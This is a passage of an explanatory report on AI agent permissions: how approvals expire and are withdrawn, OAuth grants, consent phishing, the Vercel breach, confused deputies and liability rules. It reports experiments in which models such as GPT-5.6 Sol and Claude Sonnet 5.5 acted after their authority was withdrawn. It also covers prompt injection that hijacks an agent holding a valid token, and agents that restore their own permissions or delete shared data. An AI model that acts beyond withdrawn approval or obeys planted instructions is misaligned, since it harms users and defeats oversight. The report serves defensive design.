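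| The approval ends | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| After one call | The person sees each action | It produces the most prompts |
| With the subtask | It lasts as long as the reason for it | The software needs a reliable sign that the subtask is over |
| With the session | People understand it, and nothing lingers | One session may run for days or cover several jobs |
| On a set date | It works for jobs with no clear end | It may outlast a short job or lapse during a long one |
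| When someone withdraws it | It interrupts people least | People forget that it exists |

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Lingering Authority* that permission should end when the subtask does. In one example, a programming agent needs a second file for a single step. A system called PORTICO grants access to the file for that step and revokes it when the tests pass. In the experiments, PORTICO rejected all 10 later attempts to reuse such access, while an otherwise identical system that left access open permitted all 10. Both completed the tasks equally well. The results show that access can be revoked early without hindering the work, but they don't show how often agents would misuse access left open.

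Permission to email hotels for the Barcelona trip could end when the travel service confirms the booking, or after two weeks at the latest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reserves standing permissions for routine tasks where little is at stake and mistakes are easy to reverse. Permission to add calendar entries could reasonably last until the user removes it. Payments should need either a new approval each time or a small spending limit that expires early.

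An approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security faults that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what ran, and in the other 5, it stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The remedy is to record what the approval depended on and, just before the action, check that it hasn't changed.

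### Renewing an approval

Renewing a rule automatically whenever the agent uses it avoids interruptions, but then the most frequently used rules never expire and nobody reviews them. PORTICO reopens access only after a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or a new subtask set by the controlling software. The agent's statement that it still needs the file isn't enough.

Asking about each rule as it expires would bring back approval fatigue. For reversible actions, a monthly list is better, with each rule shown beside what it has allowed, such as "Email to suppliers: 41 messages to 12 people since 1 May". Rules that the user doesn't renew should lapse. A rule for anything irreversible should have its own renewal prompt the next time such an action comes up.

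### Withdrawing an approval

Withdrawing a rule should take no more effort than creating it. Claude Code lists all its rules in one place, and removing one takes effect from the agent's next tool call. The list must be stored where the agent can't edit it, or the agent could restore its own permissions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that other people can also change a rule kept in a shared project file. When a call is blocked because a rule was withdrawn, the message to the agent should name who or what blocked it and confirm that the action didn't run, because an agent that sees only "denied" may try again.

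The software that carries out an action has to check for a valid approval when it does so, because telling the agent that an approval was withdrawn doesn't always stop it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro had five models carry out tasks during which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, although in some of those runs they could not have found out. With notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0, but a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, still went ahead in 15.

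The check has to find a single approval that is valid in every respect. Suppose a traveller approves a booking, changes the dates, approves the new version and then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still in force but covers the old dates, and the second covers the current dates but has been withdrawn. Software that checked separately for an approval in force and an approval matching the current dates would find both and make the booking without a valid approval.

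Work that the agent has already handed off is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a task that queues a message and places a reservation with an outside service. The user cancels the task, the service accepts the cancellation, the agent's access key stops working and its program exits. Another program can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

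Zhu and Wang propose to stop issuing new permissions under the old approval, have each service refuse late actions that depend on it, and account for every message in transit. In their small test suite, a scheduled action still went through when the software only cancelled the task or only retired the approval, but not when the services also refused late actions. Work that a second person has separately approved can continue, but only under that person's approval.

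This takes more engineering than deleting a rule, and is worth it mainly for agents that schedule work or hand it to other services. Simpler products can still tell users accurately what a withdrawal achieved. Zhu and Wang distinguish work that has stopped, work that is live and work whose state nobody can establish, and they never treat a timeout as proof that work has stopped. A traveller who presses "Withdraw" might see "No new bookings. One hotel request already sent, not confirmed as cancelled", with the hotel's phone number beside it.

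## Granting an agent access to an account

Withdrawing a standing rule changes what the agent's software allows, but any OAuth grant stays in force at the account provider. The Barcelona traveller's assistant, for example, still has OAuth access to the mailbox.

### How an application gets its key

1. The traveller presses "Connect mailbox". The assistant sends the traveller's browser to the mail provider with a request that identifies the assistant, lists the scopes it wants and gives the web address for the reply.
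2. The provider asks the traveller to log in and shows a consent screen with the assistant's name and the scopes.
3. If the traveller agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the assistant with a single-use code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that serves as the key. To prove that it started the request, it also presents a secret it created for the occasion.
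5. The assistant attaches the token to every request it makes to the mailbox. The provider checks the token and its scopes but doesn't ask the traveller again.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses this sequence to connect agents to tools. Access tokens often expire quickly, but the provider can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. An assistant can therefore still be reading mail months after the traveller pressed "Allow".

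Most access tokens work for anyone who has them, so if a thief copies one, the provider may be unable to tell the thief from the assistant.

### What a scope leaves out

Suppose the traveller grants the scope "send mail" so that the assistant can write to three hotels. The scope doesn't record that purpose or limit the recipients or number of messages, so it also covers a message to the traveller's employer. It doesn't end when the booking is complete. The traveller didn't agree to most of what the provider will now allow.

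*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. It never learns what amount or recipient the user specified, or that the user wanted only one transfer. When the researchers simulated calls with a different amount or recipient, every one passed a check based on scopes.

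A bank could offer narrower scopes, such as transfers of up to $500. Sharma and colleagues argue that narrower scopes still can't restrict an agent to what the user asked for, because there are too many combinations of details and some details don't exist yet when the user agrees. Nobody can write a scope in advance for "a quarter of my Citi balance", for example. They also point out that a $500 limit doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100. That is a good reason not to treat a limit as consent, but limits still cap the loss when something goes wrong.

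Many applications also request more access than they need. According to Microsoft, developers do this to make their work easier or to prepare for features they hope to add. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk access, such as reading, and requesting more when the agent first needs it. If the agent makes a call that requires more access, the tool's server refuses it and identifies the missing scope, and the application sends the user back to the consent screen. The user then decides with a particular action in mind.

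This approach has two weaknesses. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a new connection needs, the application requests every scope the server lists, so the server's developers have to keep that list short. Each later request also repeats the scopes the user already granted, so access grows as the agent takes on new jobs. Nothing in the process removes a scope when a job ends.

### Consent phishing

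In consent phishing, an attacker registers an application with a real provider and persuades someone to approve its access to their account. Ordinary phishing collects a password through a fake login page, but here the login page and consent screen are genuine, and the attacker misrepresents the application. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) warns that attackers posing as officials, journalists or event organisers have used the technique since late 2025 against prominent people, their families and their acquaintances.

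Much of the usual advice about phishing doesn't help here. Checking the web address of the consent screen doesn't reveal the attack, because the address is correct. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't help either, because the real user is logging in. Changing the password afterwards leaves the attacker's access in place, and the FBI advises victims to remove the application in their account's security settings. *The Current Landscape of OAuth Attacks* (Kaleli, Marty and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on OAuth are less common than ordinary phishing but can have severe consequences.

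Users accept consent screens out of habit, as they do other dialogs. Microsoft notes that users who are disappointed by an application are very unlikely to revoke its access.

An approval obtained this way isn't consent, because the screen misrepresents who is asking. The list of scopes may be accurate, but the applicant chose the application's name, just as the agent in the invoice example chose the name report.csv. A provider should therefore tell users which facts about the applicant it has checked. Microsoft shows a blue badge when it has verified the publisher's identity. The badge helps, though a verified publisher can still request more access than its product needs.

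AI products give attackers new places to put such a request. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, lets customers build their own chatbots. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) showed that an attacker could build one whose login button led to a consent request for the attacker's own application. The chatbot had a genuine Microsoft web address and looked much like Microsoft's own assistant. But a web address shows only which company hosts a page, and any Copilot Studio customer may have written it. The host can reduce the confusion by clearly labelling customers' chatbots. Datadog mainly recommends restricting which applications users can approve, so that security depends less on users spotting a malicious one.

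*BluePhishing* (eSecurity Planet, November 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint demonstrated that consent phishing can also target the approval of AI agents in Microsoft's login system for organisations.

Microsoft has made its default rules stricter in stages. From the summer of 2025, employees could no longer give outside applications access to their organisation's files and sites, and had to ask an administrator instead (Microsoft, 2025). That autumn, Microsoft extended the rule to mail, calendars, and Teams chats and meetings (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025). In June and July 2026, it added eight more permissions to the rule, covering contacts, tasks and information about people (Microsoft, 2026).

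These defaults still leave gaps. They don't apply to organisations that have their own policy, they exempt several popular mail programs, and they don't revoke access that users approved before each change. The list of restricted permissions in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* includes reading and changing mail but not the separate permission to send it. An organisation that wants to control which agents can email its clients should therefore set a stricter policy. Certain administrators can approve far more than other employees, which makes them attractive targets. They should use a separate account for that role, and a second person should check unusual requests.

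### The Vercel breach

Granting access can cause harm even if nobody tricked the user into it. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems through an AI tool that one of its employees used. Vercel (2026) and the tool's maker, Context.ai, each described the intrusion publicly.

In June 2025, Context.ai released an office product for consumers. Its agents prepared presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could also act in a user's other applications. Vercel wasn't a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

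In March 2026, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. Trend Micro traces the break-in to a malware infection at Context.ai around February. Context.ai hired investigators, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly through information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

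The intruder appears to have used one of those tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for organisations. From there the intruder took over the employee's Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and eventually reached internal systems. These held customers' software settings, which can include passwords and keys, and the intruder read some that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel told the customers it knew were affected to replace these credentials at once.

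Neither company explains how a token led to the takeover of a whole account, so it isn't clear which scopes allowed it. Vercel says a limited group of customers was affected, plus a small number of accounts it found later. But the compromise of Context.ai's application may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations.

Context.ai says the tokens were stolen before it shut the product down. Shutting down a product doesn't cancel a token that someone has already copied, because the account provider decides whether the token still works. A company that finds an intruder near its stored tokens should therefore have all of them cancelled immediately, even if it doesn't yet know which ones the intruder took.

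### Did the employee have the authority to agree?

In this case, authority is the most important of the six questions for judging an approval. Context.ai notes that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant these broad permissions. The grant was effective consent in Faden and Beauchamp's terms, because it satisfied the only rule the software enforced, but it may not have authorised anything on Vercel's behalf.

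One could argue that Vercel delegated the decision by leaving the setting open. Vercel controlled the setting, and an outside company can't look up Vercel's internal rules. On the fair-transaction view of consent, Context.ai would then have had some reason to rely on the grant. But a company that never changed a default may not have decided anything, like the lottery entrants who left Planet49's box ticked. Context.ai could also see that a work account was being used on a consumer product, a sign that the data might belong to an employer.

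Whether the employee had authority to grant the access probably depends on how much they granted. They may well have had authority to let a tool edit their own slides. It is much less plausible that one employee could grant access to everything a work account can open, including colleagues' files and customers' messages. Neither company has published Vercel's internal rules, so outsiders can't settle this. An agent's maker can avoid the doubt by detecting work accounts at sign-up and sending broad requests to an administrator.

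The other five questions give mixed answers:

- *Truth:* "Allow All" is at least candid about the breadth of the access, though neither account reproduces the rest of the screen.
- *Understanding:* The employee could have understood that the tool was getting wide access. Few people would also consider how well a young company guards its keys.
- *Refusal:* As far as anyone has reported, refusing would have cost the employee only the use of the tool.
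- *Coverage:* The grant covered Context.ai's agents working on the employee's documents. It can't have covered an intruder with a copied token.
- *Duration:* Neither company mentions an end date.

The intruder plainly acted without consent, however the question of authority is answered. But better consent would not necessarily have stopped the intruder. If a Vercel administrator had studied the product and approved the same access, the intruder could have stolen the token in the same way. A permission system therefore also has to limit what someone can do with stolen access.

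### The confused deputy

Someone can also misuse a grant without stealing a token, by tricking the program that holds it into using its authority on their behalf. Such a program is called a confused deputy. Dumbris (2026), in *The Confused Deputy Problem in MCP Authentication*, credits Norm Hardy with first describing the problem in 1988. A human equivalent is a hotel receptionist who is tricked into using a master key to let a stranger into a guest's room. The receptionist is allowed to use the key, but not for this person.

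An agent that follows a planted instruction is in the same position as the receptionist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the problem, in which a stranger uses text to act with the user's authority.

The tool's server can be a confused deputy too. Suppose a travel server connects many assistants to people's calendars, and the calendar provider identifies them all by the travel server's name. Once a traveller approves access for one assistant, the provider may save that approval and stop showing the prompt. Another application that uses the same server could then get access that the traveller never approved.

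Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July, sets several requirements against this:

- A server that presents many applications under one fixed name must get the user's consent for each application that registers with it, before forwarding the request to the provider.
- An application must state which server it wants a token for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other.
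- A server must not pass the application's token on to another service. It needs a separate token of its own.
- The provider must check that the address for the reply exactly matches one the application registered beforehand.

*Security Best Practices* also requires the server's consent page to name the application, list the scopes and show where the token will go. The server must record which applications each user approved, because a record that says only that the user "has consented" is too vague to be useful.

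Forbidding servers to pass tokens on also helps keep logs accurate. If a travel server forwarded an assistant's token to a calendar provider, the provider could log the request under the wrong party, and an investigator might never find out which program made it.

These rules are limited because authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and servers that run on the user's computer usually get their credentials in other ways. A provider also can't be sure which program on the user's computer is making a request, so it must display the address that will receive the reply and should add a warning if that address is on the user's computer.

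Even with every rule in place, the server has no way to check what the user agreed to. An assistant that has read a hotel review containing planted instructions still holds a valid token for the traveller's mailbox, so it could follow those instructions and the server would accept its requests.

### What the remedies fix and what they cost

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
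|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator allowlist | Employees granting access they have no authority to give | Theft from an approved application | Delay and work for administrators |
| Narrower scopes | The damage a stolen or misused token can do | Purpose, recipient and amount | More consent screens |
| Transaction-specific request | Wrong amounts and recipients | Users who stop reading | A new approval for each transaction |
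| Token naming user and agent | Doubt about who acted | A named agent doing the wrong thing | Changes at every service involved |
| Task-limited access | Calls the task didn't require | Badly stated tasks | New software at every service |

An allowlist limits employees to connecting applications that an administrator has approved. It would probably have stopped the "Allow All" grant at Vercel, or at least sent it to someone able to judge it. According to SlashID, an extension to the Model Context Protocol that became stable on 18 June 2026 similarly moves consent from the user to the system that manages an organisation's logins.

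Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* warns that restricting user consent can burden support staff and administrators, and can lead people to use accounts the organisation doesn't manage. If an employee copies client files to a private account to use a favourite tool, the restriction has made the problem worse. Administrators who get dozens of requests a week may also develop approval fatigue. Allowlists therefore work best when administrators decide each request quickly and provide an approved alternative for common jobs. They don't help private individuals, who have no administrator to ask.

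Narrower scopes are the most widely available remedy and protect against the widest range of faults. If Context.ai's token had been limited to changing a single folder of presentations, a thief would probably have got much less. Narrower scopes require more consent screens, but a server can reduce the number by putting the few scopes that one job needs in a single request.

With a transaction-specific request, the application seeks permission to pay a particular amount to a particular recipient, and the token authorizes only that payment. A proposed OAuth standard called Rich Authorization Requests allows this, and works much like dynamic linking in European payments. Sharma and colleagues object that every call then needs its own approval, which would bring back approval fatigue. The objection is sound for an agent that makes 200 calls a day, but much weaker for the two deposits the office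 manager had to pay.

With an ordinary token, a service may record an agent's action as the user's own. If the token names both the user and the agent, the service can log the action correctly, set a lower spending limit for the agent, and cut off the agent without locking out the user. Surapani and colleagues argue that a service needs a record of whose authority an agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. So if the travel assistant hands the hotel search to a second agent, the token should name that agent too. None of this stops an agent after an injected instruction takes it over, because the agent would still present its correct name.

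Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, tries to limit an agent's access to what its task requires. Each service receives the user's task and uses a language model to work out which call to expect. For the task "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", Chase expects a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it reports so that the agent can't change it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi, but any other amount or recipient needs the user's explicit approval.

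The researchers compare this to buying a house through an escrow company, which holds the money and pays each party as the contract requires. The buyer signs one contract and doesn't have to approve every payment. The company's authority also ends with the sale, so it can't take more money from the buyer's account a month later.

In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. Twenty-six of the tasks needed at least five tool calls, so PAuth could eliminate many prompts. The result is promising, but the researchers built the test themselves. Even if the 634 calls had been independent, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 0.5%.

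PAuth also relies on the strong assumptions that the user states the task unambiguously and checks it carefully, and that every service has a model that translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to produce an unnecessary prompt rather than a wrong payment, because PAuth rejects anything unexpected. Sharing the task with each service also reduces the user's privacy, since a hotel could read the rest of a traveller's plans without needing them.

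For now, an organisation can combine an allowlist with narrow scopes and an end date, and use transaction-specific requests for payments where the provider supports them. Until services can check whether each call fits what the user asked for, the agent's own software has to do it.

### How to review existing grants

Stricter rules for new grants don't revoke existing grants, as Microsoft's changes show, so someone has to review the existing ones by hand. A private user can do this in a few minutes, while an organisation should start with the grants that give the most access.

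1. *List every grant at the account provider.* The agent's own settings page may be incomplete. Individuals will find the list in their account's security settings. Organisations can use an administrator's tool that shows each application, its permissions and who approved it. Microsoft's covers Google Workspace and Salesforce as well as its own services. The list should include consumer products that employees joined with a work account.

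2. *Find out what each grant is for.* Somebody should be able to name the task and confirm that it is still going on. If nobody can, remove the grant. An application that turns out to be necessary can ask again.

3. *Check who had the authority to approve it.* For a work account, that means a person who can answer for the data, such as the head of the team whose files the agent reads. If the person who approved it lacked that authority, the right person should decide afresh. Silence from that person shouldn't count as approval.

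4. *Compare the scopes with the work.* An assistant that only adds calendar entries doesn't need to read mail. Since later requests tend to add scopes and keep the old ones, the surest way to narrow a grant is to remove it and connect the application again with less access.

5. *Remove unwanted grants at the provider.* Deleting the application or changing the password may leave its access in place. Afterwards, check that the grant has gone from the list and that the application can no longer reach the account. A token it already holds may keep working until it expires.

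6. *Treat a suspicious application as a break-in.* Removing it stops further access but doesn't undo what it has done. Look for messages it sent, files it shared and rules that forward mail elsewhere. Replace any passwords or keys that it could have read. Vercel gave its customers similar advice, warning that deleting a project or account doesn't make exposed credentials safe.

7. *Set a date for the next review.* Record the purpose, the person responsible and an end date for every grant that stays. An organisation should also set up an alert for each new grant of broad access, so that an administrator can question it the same day.

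In the review, the Barcelona traveller might find one travel assistant that can read all mail, send messages and edit the calendar. The traveller can remove the whole grant if the trip is over, or reconnect only the calendar and send the hotel emails by hand if another trip is coming up.

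## Who answers when an approved action does harm

When an agent pays the wrong company or sends out a confidential file, somebody has to bear the loss. The agent's maker can point to a log entry showing that the user pressed "Allow". The user can reply that the approval wasn't consent, because the prompt was misleading or covered a different action. Courts have decided very few such disputes about AI agents, but banks and their customers have argued for years over payments that customers were tricked into approving.

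### Two rules for people who were tricked into paying

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which someone deceives a customer into authorising a payment. Proof that the customer approved the payment doesn't defeat the claim. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) covers customers who thought the money was going to someone else, and customers who knew who would receive it but believed a lie about what the payment was for.

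The customer's bank normally has to pay the refund within five business days, and the bank that received the money then covers half the cost. The customer's bank can deduct up to £100, doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, and can reject claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. It can also refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, which means far more than ordinary carelessness. The deduction and the gross negligence exception don't apply to vulnerable customers.

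The rule doesn't cover international transfers, card payments or payments through a cryptocurrency exchange. It also excludes disputes with genuine suppliers, so a traveller can't use it to claim for a noisy hotel. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the limit was going to be £415,000, but the regulator lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

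In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise the loss to $500, and a consumer who doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the statement showing them can lose whatever the thief takes after that. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise these limits.

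US regulators treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks someone into revealing a login code and uses it to move their money. If the fraudster instead persuades the person to send the money themselves, the transfer falls outside the definition because the consumer started it, even though they may have understood just as little.

| | UK reimbursement rule | US Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
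| Customer tricked into sending money | Usually refunded | Usually not refunded |
| Careless customer | Refunded unless grossly negligent | Carelessness doesn't reduce the refund |
| Largest refund required | £85,000 | No fixed limit |
| Who pays | Both banks, half each | The customer's bank |

### What each rule gives banks a reason to do

Under Regulation E, a bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, so it has a strong reason to keep thieves out of accounts and to hold good evidence of authorisation. It has much less reason to stop a customer from paying a fraudster, because the customer will bear the loss. A similar rule for agents would reward companies for collecting approvals, whether or not users understood them.

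Under the UK rule, the sending and receiving banks both lose money when a scam succeeds. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found the clearest change among receiving banks, which now had a financial reason to look for fraudsters among their own account holders. The monthly value of APP fraud fell by about 21% compared with 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Preventing fraud and handling claims cost banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year.

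The rule applied to all banks at once, so there is no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the banks that had the most beforehand, which Frontier Economics treats as a sign that the rule worked, though banks with unusually bad figures might have improved anyway. The evaluation covers only the first year, and some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% between banks, partly because banks recorded cases differently. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026 in response to these uneven results.

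The fall in fraud suggests that the rule prevents some scams as well as compensating victims, although nobody can say how much of the fall it caused. Critics quoted in Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) say it compensates victims without stopping the scams.

### How these rules would apply to an agent

Suppose the Barcelona traveller, who lives in New York, gives their assistant access to their bank account and tells it to pay a hotel $1,400, but it pays $2,400. According to the official commentary on Regulation E, consumers who give someone such as a family member or co-worker access to their account are fully liable if that person exceeds the authority they were given, until the consumers tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unsettled whether this rule covers AI agents, but the bank could argue that it does. The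 traveller might then have to recover the extra $1,000 from the hotel or the assistant's maker, even though they never consented to it.

The UK rule would help some users of agents. If a prompt injection produced a misleading prompt and the user approved a transfer to a fraudster's UK bank account, the user was deceived and probably has a claim. If a standing rule let the payment through without a prompt, the fraudster deceived only the agent, but the UK rule's wording requires that the customer be deceived. A payment that the agent sends to the wrong person by mistake isn't covered, because there is no fraud.

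Neither rule covers a leaked client list or a deleted folder. Jenkins and colleagues point to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and can make its maker liable for defects without proof of fault. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It might help someone whose agent destroyed their family photos, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as an overpriced room.

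The UK's approach of sharing the cost among the companies best able to prevent the harm would suit agents too. An agent's maker decides how many prompts to show and what they contain, and it can measure how often people miss a dangerous request. Making it pay part of the loss would give it a reason to use that knowledge. But small developers might struggle to pay, and some agents are free software with no company behind them.

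### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people who built it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. They received much of the blame, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

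Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, apply the idea to people who use agents. They warn that a user may take the blame for a booking that went wrong despite little insight into how the agent chose it, while the developer says the agent was acting at the user's request.

Suppose an office manager has answered 99 harmless prompts since the morning. In the hundredth, the agent requests permission to send a supplier a file that contains the firm's client list, and the manager approves it within a second. According to Jenkins and colleagues, effective oversight requires a person to have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow when something looks wrong. The manager could have refused and had the authority to do so. Whether they had enough information depends on what the prompt showed.

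Even if the prompt had been clear, the manager had probably stopped reading by then, since Anthropic's testers missed nearly all the dangerous commands they saw after 50 prompts. A maker that relies on a person at that point knows, or could easily find out, that the check will usually fail. If it then blames the manager for the leak, it is using the manager as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

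The comparison with the pilots is limited because they had minutes to save the plane, whereas the manager could have taken a break. If the prompt plainly showed "client list, 340 names and addresses", the manager had a fair chance to prevent the leak and bears some responsibility for missing it. The manager would bear more if this had been only the third prompt of the day.

Responsibility also depends on who is making the claim. The clients trusted the firm with their details, so the firm should answer to them, whatever went wrong inside its software. The firm can then ask the agent's maker to cover part of the loss, and in that claim the 99 earlier prompts should count heavily against the maker.

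### When the user switched off the safeguard

Some users deserve less sympathy. Suppose a programmer reads a clear warning, turns on a mode that skips every prompt, and has the agent work on a database that colleagues depend on, which the agent then deletes. Nobody misled the programmer, who gained speed while other people bore much of the risk. If makers had to pay for every such loss, they might remove options that careful people use safely, for instance inside a sandbox. Many legal systems let courts reduce compensation when the claimant's carelessness contributed to the harm.

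This argument is sound if the user had a reasonable alternative, but weaker if the product showed so many pointless prompts that skipping them was the only practical way to work. Skipping prompts is so common among Claude Code users that a maker can hardly call it unforeseeable. An employer who sets deadlines that nobody could meet with the prompts on should also share the blame. Users who turn off prompts accept the risk of ordinary mistakes, but not of a serious fault that the maker knew about and concealed.

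People might also stop being careful if someone else always pays. The UK figures are mildly reassuring. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sees no sign that customers have become significantly less cautious, and Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 banks rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2%, for lack of caution. But Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy. People are unlikely to become careless because of a protection they don't know about, so these figures don't show how users would behave if an agent's maker advertised a refund guarantee.

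A rule for agents could keep a small deduction and an exception for gross negligence. Approving a bad request when tired shouldn't count as gross negligence, and neither should ignoring a general warning. If ignoring a general warning did count, makers would have a reason to protect themselves by putting warnings on every prompt, and the extra text would make people read even less.

### Does a user's permission bind the owner of a website?

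A user can also give an agent permission that someone else disputes. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned whether an agent may access an online shop when the customer agrees but the shop's owner objects.

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025 with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products weren't allowed in Amazon's store. The assistant used the store anyway and didn't identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

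Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the district court sided with Amazon, finding that an agent may break state and federal law by entering accounts on a site that prohibits it, even with the user's permission. The court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out, but the appeals court suspended the order before it took full effect.

On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. The court also noted that Amazon's reading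 of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping the agent get in.

The judges decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so they didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough when Amazon objects. Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as for negligence. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for customers.

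Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, in the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This accusation could matter because the appeals court left room for a different result on new facts.

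Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Users who tried to shop on Amazon through Muse saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

The ruling protects users from one kind of blame but may expose them to another. If the user counts as the visitor to an online shop, the shop can treat using a forbidden agent as the customer's own breach of its terms, and might close the account. Few customers would expect that when they approve a purchase. An agent should therefore identify itself to the sites it visits, and if its maker knows that a site prohibits agents, the prompt should warn the user before they approve anything there.

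### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a legal standard for the people who supervise certain AI systems. The company that provides the system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
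- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A different article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

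Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and essential services, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The article would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but it wouldn't cover the Barcelona travel assistant or most programming agents.

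The article was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company planning around the later dates should check them against the current text of the Act.

The reference to automation bias is useful because it requires designers to plan for overreliance. But Article 14 doesn't limit how many prompts a person can get in a day or set the share of errors they must catch. A provider might try to comply by telling staff in the manual not to trust the system too much. Jenkins and colleagues warn against treating a person who is nominally "in the loop" as effective oversight. The unsafe approval rate would be much better evidence than a warning in the manual of whether overseers can do what the article requires.

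### What the record must contain

A log that contains only "approved by user, 10:47" can't settle any of these disputes. The table shows a fuller record for the weak version of the invoice prompt, in which the agent asked to send report.csv to the auditor. The times and counts are invented.

| What to record | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What was shown | The full prompt, with its layout and buttons | Whether the description was truthful and refusing was easy |
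| What ran | Email to the auditor with report.csv attached, 412 raw rows | Whether the approval covered the action |
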